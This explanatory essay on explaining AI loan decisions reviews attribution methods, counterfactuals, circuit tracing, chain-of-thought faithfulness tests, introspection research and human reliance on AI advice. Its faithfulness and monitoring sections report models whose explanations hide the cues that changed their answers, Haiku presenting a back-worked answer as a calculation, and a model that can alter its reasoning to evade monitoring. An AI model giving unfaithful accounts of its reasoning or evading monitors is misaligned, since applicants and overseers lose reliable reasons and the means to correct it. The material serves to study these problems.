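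A model with a single input shows why the scores fail. Suppose a network estimates a 30% chance of default for someone with no debts and 50% for the applicant, who owes £10,000. Against a baseline of no debts, completeness fixes the score for debt at 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, whatever the network estimates for debts in between. If the estimate rises steadily with debt, paying off £1,000 would lower the applicant's estimated risk. If it instead rises to 60% at £8,000 and then falls steadily to 50% at £10,000, the same payment would raise her estimated risk.

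Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any score and any two ways the model might behave near the applicant. They state the result in terms of a test that uses only the score to decide between the two behaviours. Its specificity and sensitivity are its guaranteed chances of being right about models of the first and the second kind, and for every such test

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

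Tossing a coin achieves equality, with both at 0.5. So nobody can guarantee that the score improves on a coin.

This is a worst case, and real networks might behave better. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, and compared the attributions with what happened when they changed each input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain slopes and LIME did much better on some of the tables of numbers, but no method clearly beat guessing on pictures. The choice of baseline also affected the results for integrated gradients, and there was no way to tell in advance which baseline would work.

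Several options remain despite the theorem. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. For small enough changes, the plain slope is reliable. For larger changes, the lender can answer the applicant's question directly by changing the figure and running the network again.

Repeated runs can also replace an attribution in harder cases. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a watermark covering ten pixels affects a diagnosis, and the model's output cannot change faster than its inputs. About 20,000 runs would have a more than 90% chance of detecting an effect greater than 1% from a 5% change in those pixels, with no false alarms. A small network can complete these runs quickly, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together.

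### Counterfactual explanations

The kind of statement that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest for laypeople, which says what would have changed the outcome, is a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such statements in 2017, partly with European data protection law in mind. The usual method searches for an altered application x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

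where x is the real application, y′ is the output the applicant would like, and d measures the distance between the two applications. The first term pulls the search towards an approval and the second keeps x′ close to the original. Raising λ makes the search insist more on the approval.

Usually there are many such changes. Imagine a lender that approves anyone whose income minus twice their yearly debt repayments is at least £20,000. The applicant earns £30,000 and repays £8,000, which gives £14,000. Any of these changes would have been enough:

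| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Income rises to £36,000 | 36,000 − 2 × 8,000 = 20,000 |
| Repayments fall to £5,000 | 30,000 − 2 × 5,000 = 20,000 |
| Income rises to £32,000 and repayments fall to £6,000 | 32,000 − 2 × 6,000 = 20,000 |

Which change is closest depends on the distance measure d. The cut in repayments is closest in pounds, at £3,000, but the rise in income is closest in percentages, at 20% compared with 37.5% for the cut. Neither measure accounts for which change the applicant could make.

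Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the altered figures, which is an advantage over a feature attribution. But a true counterfactual can still mislead by omission. The lender in the earlier example could write that it would have approved the applicant if their income had been higher, without mentioning that a fuller phone battery would have had the same effect. A fairer letter would list several changes, including any that the lender finds embarrassing.

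The applicant may also be unable to change one figure in her file without changing others. If she moves to a better-paid job, her income rises but her months in the job go back to zero, and the network may refuse her again. The lender may also have retrained its model by the time she reapplies. With a deep network, the search may turn up tiny changes that flip the output for no sensible reason. Designers can exclude some of these by fixing inputs such as age and requiring the altered application to resemble real ones, but each restriction they choose also affects the explanation.

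### Circuit tracing

A counterfactual does not explain the network's calculation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out that calculation from the numbers inside the network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that the AI company Anthropic developed for language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024.

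A language model contains two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another. The other layers process the information at each position, using units called neurons, like those in the loan network. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons can be hard to interpret.

The researchers therefore train a replacement model, in which a second network imitates the neuron layers. This second network has far more units than the original, and training penalises it for using many at once. The units are also called features, which here means parts of the model rather than its inputs. The version for Haiku has 30 million features. Roughly a hundred are active at any position in a text, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or state capitals.

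The replacement model imitates the original only roughly. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest replacement for an 18-layer research model on prompts where the original was right but not very confident, and the two models predicted the same next token half the time. To study a particular prompt, they copy the attention patterns from the original model and add error terms that correct any remaining difference. The output then matches exactly, though the replacement may still compute it differently.

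Next they draw an attribution graph, which links the words of the prompt to the active features and the features to the output. The strength of a link from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the links into a feature add up to its total input. A short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program removes the less influential ones. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, and the smaller graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then group the remaining features by meaning.

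For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph suggested that Haiku goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and also takes a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. Since the graph comes from the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations inside Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate step about the state, which its answer alone could not have shown.

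The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published cases come from these successes. Even then, it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Because it copies the model's attention patterns, it also doesn't explain why the model attends to one word and not another, which for many prompts is the most important part. If a language model recommends refusing a loan after reading a long file, the lender may most want to know why the model picked out one missed payment on page six. Newer versions of the method can trace some of this.

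### Circuit tracing in 2026

Anthropic released circuit-tracing tools in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*), and other groups have extended the approach. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that processes images, though human experts work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to an image generator, where each graph explains one internal feature at one step, not a whole image.

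The replacement model may not be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model. They studied how it chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "the parents are". About 200 neurons accounted for the choice almost completely. The model still favored the right verb when the researchers set all the other neurons to their average values, but not when they did this to the 200 instead. They also found neurons for the step from a city to its state and could change the model's answer by adjusting them.

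Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, give a reason why neurons do so well. They examined 13 replacement networks of the kind used in circuit tracing. In the later layers of the language models, more than half of the feature activity typically came from features that had each copied a single neuron. The remaining features varied more between training runs, so two auditors who trained the tool separately could get partly different explanations of the same model. The learned features had one clear advantage, which was that they could pick out about three quarters of a large set of two-word phrases, while individual neurons picked out almost none.

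Replacement models are also improving, though slowly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 for a new design, compared with 0.577 for an older one with the same number of active features. The score is the share of the influence on the output that runs from the prompt through features. The rest, nearly two fifths even with the new design, starts in error terms, which nobody can interpret.

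Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the whole field, that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is supposed to account for. Training the replacement for a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, and they consider the largest models out of reach for now. Most methods also explain one token at a time, while a model that thinks before recommending a refusal may write thousands of tokens.

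Partial coverage is most dangerous when an auditor is looking for something that shouldn't be there. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and announces that it found no circuit for deception, though one could be in the other 70%. Similarly, an auditor who finds no sign that a lending model uses ethnicity could have missed it in the part she didn't examine, so she should report how much of the model she examined.

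### Proved impossible, or only unsolved

The two impossibility results concern summaries that give each input a single score or rank. They don't apply to circuit tracing, which can describe intermediate steps and interactions between inputs. They also don't show that deep networks are inexplicable in general. Bilodeau and colleagues' counterexamples, for instance, are easy to understand when plotted.

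Nobody has proved that researchers can't trace a large model's decisions in full. Barez and colleagues call the problems with coverage, cost and control "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". That is a judgement about future research, and past results give some reason for caution. In 2023 researchers published an account of how small networks learn certain algebraic operations. A second team argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. Several groups had studied these toy networks closely. Models may also use concepts that people have no words for, so even a complete trace might be hard to turn into a reason.

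Some loss is unavoidable whatever the method, since, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out.

### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that lenders and courts should use models simple enough to serve as their own explanations, such as a short list of rules or a points system. An explanation that matched a black-box model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it misdescribes one decision in ten, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them.

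Rudin's best-known example concerns predicting arrests. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have used, draws on a long questionnaire, and its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues produced a one-sentence rule that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. The rule was about as accurate as COMPAS on records from one Florida county. This is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but it shows less about deep networks, since COMPAS isn't known to be one.

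In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released data on thousands of home-equity borrowers for a competition in explaining black-box models. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model, and reported that it was about as accurate as the best unreadable ones they had tried, including neural networks. Loan files like these contain a few dozen figures that already mean something, such as the number of late payments, so a deep network may have little to discover in them. One dataset can't show that a readable model would do as well for every lender, but any lender can run the same comparison on its own records before accepting that it needs a network.

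A readable model also makes some faults easier to find. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) built one to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it was as accurate as the unreadable models they compared it with. Its curves showed that it rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, which is why they survived more often. A doctor who used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed people, so the researchers wanted experts to be able to correct that part of it. A network trained on the same records would probably learn the same pattern, possibly without anyone noticing.

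Making a model readable reduces its performance much more when it works with pictures and free text. No single pixel or word means much by itself, so a short rule can't capture much. Researchers are trying to build networks that are easier to understand, and Barez and colleagues describe one in which training forces almost all the weights to zero. With fewer than 1% of the weights active, the circuits for particular tasks become small enough to analyse, but the model gets worse at its tasks. A larger model recovers some of the loss. So far the method is hard to extend beyond tens of millions of active weights, a tiny fraction of what GPT-3 had in 2020, and it needs much more computing power than ordinary training.

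One early design made each neuron compete with its neighbours so that a few strong neurons would come to stand for clear concepts. Many of them did, but the network kept other information in the weak signals of the losing neurons, and a later step amplified those signals. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace each weight with a curve that people can plot and inspect, but nobody has convincingly shown that they work at the scale of large language models.

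A concept bottleneck model is a compromise that suits a lender with both figures and documents. A network first converts the raw material into a list of concepts that people chose in advance, such as "has missed a payment" or "income is seasonal", and a simple model decides from those alone. The officer can check each concept against the documents, and the applicant can dispute it. Accuracy falls if the list omits something important. For example, if an applicant's letter explains that her missed payments were the bank's mistake, the explanation doesn't help her unless the list includes a concept for bank errors.

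## Can a model explain its own decision?

A concept bottleneck model can give reasons only from a list its designers wrote in advance, but a language model can write the applicant a paragraph about her missed payments without such a list. The paragraph counts as "explainability by" only if the missed payments influenced the recommendation, which researchers can partly test without looking inside the model.

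### The hint test

The usual test plants a known influence and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. A lender could run it like this:

1. Give the model a file and record its recommendation.
2. Give it the same file with a cue added, such as a note that a senior manager would refuse this applicant.
3. Keep only the cases where the recommendation changes to the one the cue suggests.
4. Count how often the model's written reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

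The result of step 4 is the faithfulness rate. Only the note differs between the two files, so if the recommendation changes, the note is almost certainly the cause. In that case, an explanation that covers only debts is unfaithful, even if everything in it is true.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. One of their cues was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. Models followed the cues but didn't mention them in their explanations. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length is not a sign of reliability.

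Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 models with public weights, from nine model families. He used 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 on general academic subjects and 198 on graduate-level science. Each model answered every question seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. Five types added text to the question and moved the model to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases. The sixth only reordered the options and rarely worked, so Young left it out of the main results.

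Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint appeared in the working as a reason for the answer. It did in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The table also shows the results of a more lenient scoring method.

| What the hint told the model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
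| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By the judge's count, models mentioned hints that looked like cheating more often than hints that invited them to defer to someone. Young suggests that training encourages models to flag ethical violations. He also cites a test of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The influences in a loan file are more likely to resemble a manager's opinion than a stolen answer key, so a lender should probably worry about the lower rates of mention.

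Model size explained almost none of the variation. In the two families where Young compared generations, the newer model scored higher. He concludes that training matters more than size. But the 12 models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference was responsible.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% on this test, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the two studies judged the answers differently. A faithfulness rate therefore depends a good deal on the test.

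### What counts as mentioning the hint

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A list of 38 text patterns found a mention of the hint in 74.4% of them. The rate rose to 82.6% when three language models also judged the cases where the patterns found none (the lenient method in the table). The third method, which used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, gave 69.7%.

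Most of the disagreement is about whether working that mentions the hint must also depend on it to count as faithful. If the working begins "A professor favours B, but I should check this myself" and goes on to argue for B, the pattern list counts it as faithful because it mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the argument depended on the professor. Of the 2,034 cases with the professor hint, the lenient method classed 883 as faithful that Claude Sonnet 4 classed as unfaithful, and the reverse happened in only two.

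The two methods gave the same verdict in 56.5% of those cases, which sounds like moderate agreement. But the lenient method called nearly everything faithful, so even unrelated verdicts would have matched about 53.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

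The choice of method also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B came first by the lenient method and seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable, which is hard to reconcile with these changes. Young also didn't compare the methods with labels from human readers, so there is no independent standard for judging which is most accurate. The stricter question is the right one for the applicant, because she wants to know what decided her case rather than which facts the model mentioned.

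### The working and the answer

A loan officer may never see the model's written reasoning, because many products show only the final answer or a summary. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), developers withhold the rest because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out.

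Mentions of influences appear far more often in a model's working than in its answer. Using a simple keyword search, Young found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the workings but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two texts case by case, in 10,506 cases where the model had given the hinted answer:

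| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Working only | 55.4% |
| Working and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

The data don't support Young's description of the models as suppressing what their working contains. The prompt told them to select one answer and didn't ask them to justify it, so a model that replied with only a letter would count as leaving the hint out. The keywords also include "consistent" and "source", which can easily turn up by chance in thousands of words of working. A fairer test would ask each model for its reasons and then look for the hint. Until someone runs that test, a lender would be wise to store the working and let the officer read it.

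### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Hint tests become less informative as models get harder to mislead, because fewer answers change. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a test without this problem. If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They show an observer one case and the model's answer, and ask what the model will answer in a second case that differs slightly. The observer predicts once without the model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

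gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about matters such as heart disease, income and employees who might quit. Five other language models served as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with gains from 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when those models were stronger. So a model's explanations of its own answers seem to contain information that an outsider can't work out from the answers.

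Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Most misleading explanations weren't like this one. In the income task, they were more common when education or occupation differed between the two cases, but not when sex, race or age did. The researchers think models mostly have trouble putting the main factors into words.

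The results are good evidence that the explanations are useful but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because an explanation can be one without the other, as with the highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's example.

### When the task needs the working

Defenders of chain of thought object that hint tests use multiple-choice questions, which a capable model can often answer without writing anything first, so the written reasoning contributes little to the answer. But a model can perform only a limited number of steps in computing one token. If a problem needs more, the model has to write intermediate results into the text, and a reader should see at least part of the real calculation.

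Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested part of this argument. For questions that a model had answered correctly, they changed one step of its working, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. A right answer meant that the altered step hadn't determined the result, while a wrong one usually meant that the model had followed the altered text.

| Task for Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model | Questions it normally gets right | Altered cases that ended in a wrong answer |
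|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Academic knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers had altered numbers in the arithmetic problems and statements in the other tasks, so the type of change could have caused the difference. To check, they altered statements in the easy arithmetic problems, which led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases, and numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems, which led to wrong answers in 64.5%. Difficulty mattered far more than the type of change. A second small model showed the same pattern. The pattern was weaker in a third model, trained specifically to reason, because it rarely followed the altered steps.

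The experiment supports the defenders' claim that a model's written working affects its answer more when the task is hard for the model. But it doesn't test whether the working includes everything else that affected the answer. A model could rely on both its written calculation of the applicant's debts and her device's battery level, which it never mentioned.

Jia and Mu see two problems with monitoring a model through its written reasoning. On easy tasks the text is irrelevant, and on hard ones the model follows a wrong step before anyone can intervene. The second problem doesn't apply to loans, because an officer can read all the reasoning before the bank sends the letter. She should look for any wrong step that led to the refusal.

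She would still want to know whether the working in front of her is faithful, and reading it closely doesn't help much. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) had a language model judge from the text alone which workings were faithful. Its balanced accuracy on workings by Qwen3 ranged from 0.44 to 0.67 across five datasets, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that used Qwen3's internal activations averaged about 0.75, but it needs access to the weights and would still misjudge about one working in four.

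### Current frontier models

The defence also gets weaker as models improve, because fewer tasks need written working. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could do many more tasks without it, and that the model showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability is how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading the working. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, but still finds the model's working readable and informative.

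GPT-6 Astra is also much better than earlier OpenAI models at changing the content of its written reasoning when instructed to. OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. A bank wouldn't give its lending model such instructions, so the more important finding for the bank is that GPT-6 Astra can do more without writing anything down.

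These reports don't give a faithfulness rate that a lender could compare with Young's. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish, and found that none reports a full set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some results but measure faithfulness differently. Anthropic's internal audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. On this evidence, the reasoning that newer models write out may be unfaithful less often but leave out more.

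### How a model adds

Hint tests show that an explanation left something out, and circuit tracing can sometimes show what the model did instead. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced how it reached 95. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, Haiku described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

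That method is correct, but the trace shows no sign that the model used it. Haiku probably learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and separately learned to add by being trained to predict the right number. Nothing in training forced the two to match. The same could be true of credit decisions, since people have written a great deal about why banks refuse loans. A model can learn from that writing what a refusal letter should contain, regardless of what its own recommendations depend on.

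Having the model write its reasons before its answer doesn't remove the problem. In another case, the researchers asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round down, and mentioned that they had got 4. Haiku couldn't compute the cosine. The trace showed that it worked backwards from the 4 to a cosine that would produce it, but in its written reasoning Haiku presented that value as the result of a calculation.

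### Training models to report their reasons

If nothing in ordinary training makes a model's explanations match its decisions, developers could add training that does. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tried this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of one kind, such as flats or refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and each character gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The character always chose the option with the higher total:

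score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

Here the a's describe the option and the w's are the character's weights. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character but never showed them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and estimated from these which weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute.

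GPT-4o's reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the actual ones, and GPT-4o-mini's had a correlation of 0.50. Without the training on choices, their reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with those weights, so common sense about flats doesn't explain the result. The researchers then trained the models on the true weights for half the characters, as examples of accurate reports, and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also made the models more accurate about preferences that nobody had deliberately taught them.

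A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights, and a correlation of 0.75 means they account for about 56%. A correlation of 0.75 is impressive for a model that has never seen the weights, but it is too low for a refusal letter, which must give the applicant the correct main reason in her own case. The choices were also far simpler than a loan decision, with five listed attributes and a rule that only added them up.

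A lender could copy the method, but it would first have to estimate from the model's decisions which weights the model really uses, and it could then put those estimates directly in the letter. Self-reports would add information only if they stayed accurate for decisions the estimates don't cover. The result on untaught preferences is encouraging, though Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models are observing their own processing.

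### Can models observe their own processing?

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this more directly in 2025, by changing a model's internal state and asking whether it noticed. He found a pattern of activations that represents some concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations while asking, in a prompt unrelated to the concept, whether the model detected an injected thought. The best Claude models reported an injected thought and named the concept about a fifth of the time under the best conditions. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported an injected thought.

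Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that this and similar results fall short of introspection. They set two conditions for it: a report must depend on internal states that nobody could infer from the input alone, and the model must represent something about its own processing, not merely be affected by it. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large would usually be right without examining itself.

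Lindsey's design meets their first condition, because the text stays the same. It doesn't settle the second, since a model might just be reacting to an unusual state. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt alone, without directly altering its activations. Four models with public weights often reported these as injections too, even when told to distinguish the two. This suggests they were detecting something unusual rather than injections in particular. The researchers couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

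Singh and colleagues found a simpler flaw in work by Ji-An and colleagues, who had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activations while it read them. Ji-An and colleagues took the model's success at predicting the groups as a sign of introspection, but Singh and colleagues showed that a basic classifier given only the input words did at least as well. When they defined the groups in a way unrelated to meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the larger group.

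Other experiments in 2026 had mixed results. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight models with up to 15 billion weights and asked the models whether anything had changed. None did better than chance. In two of the models, a simple classifier that read the activations could detect the change with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, so the activations contained information that the models didn't use in their answers. A model that Ferrara trained for the task reported such changes almost perfectly.

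In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead asked three small models which of ten positions in a text had been altered. The models were right 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but the researchers had selected the concepts that each model located best. They also found a few attention components that affect whether the model reports a change, and one or two others that help select the position. In their view, noticing an internal anomaly does count as introspection if the report depends on it.

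How well a model can locate an altered sentence depends heavily on the set-up. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found that a model with 32 billion weights succeeded 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but 37.7% when they made it a few layers later. Guessing would succeed 11.1% of the time. A simple classifier could partly recover the location even from a network with random weights. The change leaves such an obvious trace that a model may be able to report it without any general ability to examine itself.

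The dispute has limited relevance to the refused applicant because the experiments concern large artificial disturbances. A model that can report which sentence someone tampered with may still be unable to report why it recommended a refusal.

### People misreport their reasons too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked directly. In later experiments by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photo. Most didn't notice and went on to explain why they had picked it.

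Psychologists call this confabulation, and it looks very much like a failed hint test. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their behaviour with the same general theories an observer would use, and Haiku's account of addition fits that description. Their conclusion may be too strong for both people and models. Plunkett and colleagues cite evidence that people can sometimes describe their own decisions accurately, and Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of themselves were more informative than an outsider's.

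A bank should demand more from a model than from a loan officer, partly because it can check the model's explanation more easily. It can run the model on the same file with and without the manager's note, thousands of times if necessary, while an officer would remember the file. The higher standard is also more important for the model, because a hidden influence in it can affect everyone who applies, while an officer's odd habits affect only the applicants she sees.

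Stated reasons protect applicants because someone can check them. An ombudsman can't see what swayed an officer, but he can find out whether the applicant missed three payments and whether the bank's policy is to refuse people who have. Confabulation does weaken the idea that reasons protect applicants by revealing what caused the decision.

The same check works on a refusal that a language model drafted, even if the explanation isn't faithful. The policy must exist independently of the model, because a model can produce a respectable reason for almost any decision. The check misses selective treatment. If the model recommends refusing people with three missed payments only when their phone batteries are usually flat, every refusal letter will cite the missed payments, which are a true and sufficient reason. Someone can find the pattern only by comparing refused applicants with approved applicants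 who have the same payment record.

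## How people use AI advice and explanations

The reason given for a decision protects an applicant only if someone checks it. The loan officer may find the model's explanation sensible and sign the refusal without checking it. She may also distrust the system so much that she rejects correct advice. Researchers have measured both mistakes, mostly with paid volunteers on short tasks and sometimes with doctors.

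### Measuring reliance

The most informative study design records a person's judgment of a case before and after they see the AI's advice, so researchers can tell what the advice changed. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study, used this design with general practitioners. They diagnosed ten skin lesions from pictures and patient details, then reconsidered each diagnosis after seeing AI advice that was sometimes wrong.

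When the person and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, there are four possible results:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person was right to resist |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice helped |

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded the answers that teams of experienced players gave before and after AI advice in two trivia tournaments. Each team agreed on a first answer, saw suggestions from two AI agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave the answer that counted. The teams swapped a right answer for a wrong suggestion only 1.7% of the time, and missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with a right suggestion. The 1.7% figure seems to include questions on which both agents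 were right and couldn't mislead the team, so it probably understates the effect of wrong advice.

Most experiments on explanations show people the advice without first asking for their own answer. They count overreliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. This gives much higher figures because it includes people who would have made the same mistake unaided. An officer who tossed a coin for every file would "accept" half of all wrong yes-or-no recommendations without reading any of them. Such figures are still useful for comparing two groups that judged the same cases, one with explanations and one without.

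### Why more agreement is no gain in itself

Explanations often make people agree with an AI system more. What that does to their accuracy depends on how good the advice is. For yes-or-no decisions,

accuracy = a × F + (1 − a) × R

where a is the share of the advice that is right, F is how often people follow right advice, and R is how often they override wrong advice. Suppose an explanation makes the officer agree 10 percentage points more often, whether the advice is right or wrong. F rises by 0.10 and R falls by 0.10, so her accuracy changes by (2a − 1) × 0.10. If the AI is right 75% of the time, she gains five points without getting any better at telling good advice from bad. If it is right half the time, she gains nothing, and if it is right less often than that, she gets worse.

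This is close to what happened in an experiment on used cars. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices in 16 adverts were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict. Some also saw the two separate verdicts, some a written explanation, and some both. The researchers chose the adverts so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, according to three car experts.

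| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Accuracy | Accuracy if the AI were right 50% of the time | Accuracy if it were right 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations as well | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% | 56.4% | 45.9% |

The last two columns are hypothetical. They assume that people would follow and override a less accurate AI at the same rates because they wouldn't notice the difference. That is plausible, because participants never found out whether their answers were right. The fuller display improved decisions only because the AI was usually right. Anyone who agreed with it every time would have scored 75%, higher than any group's average.

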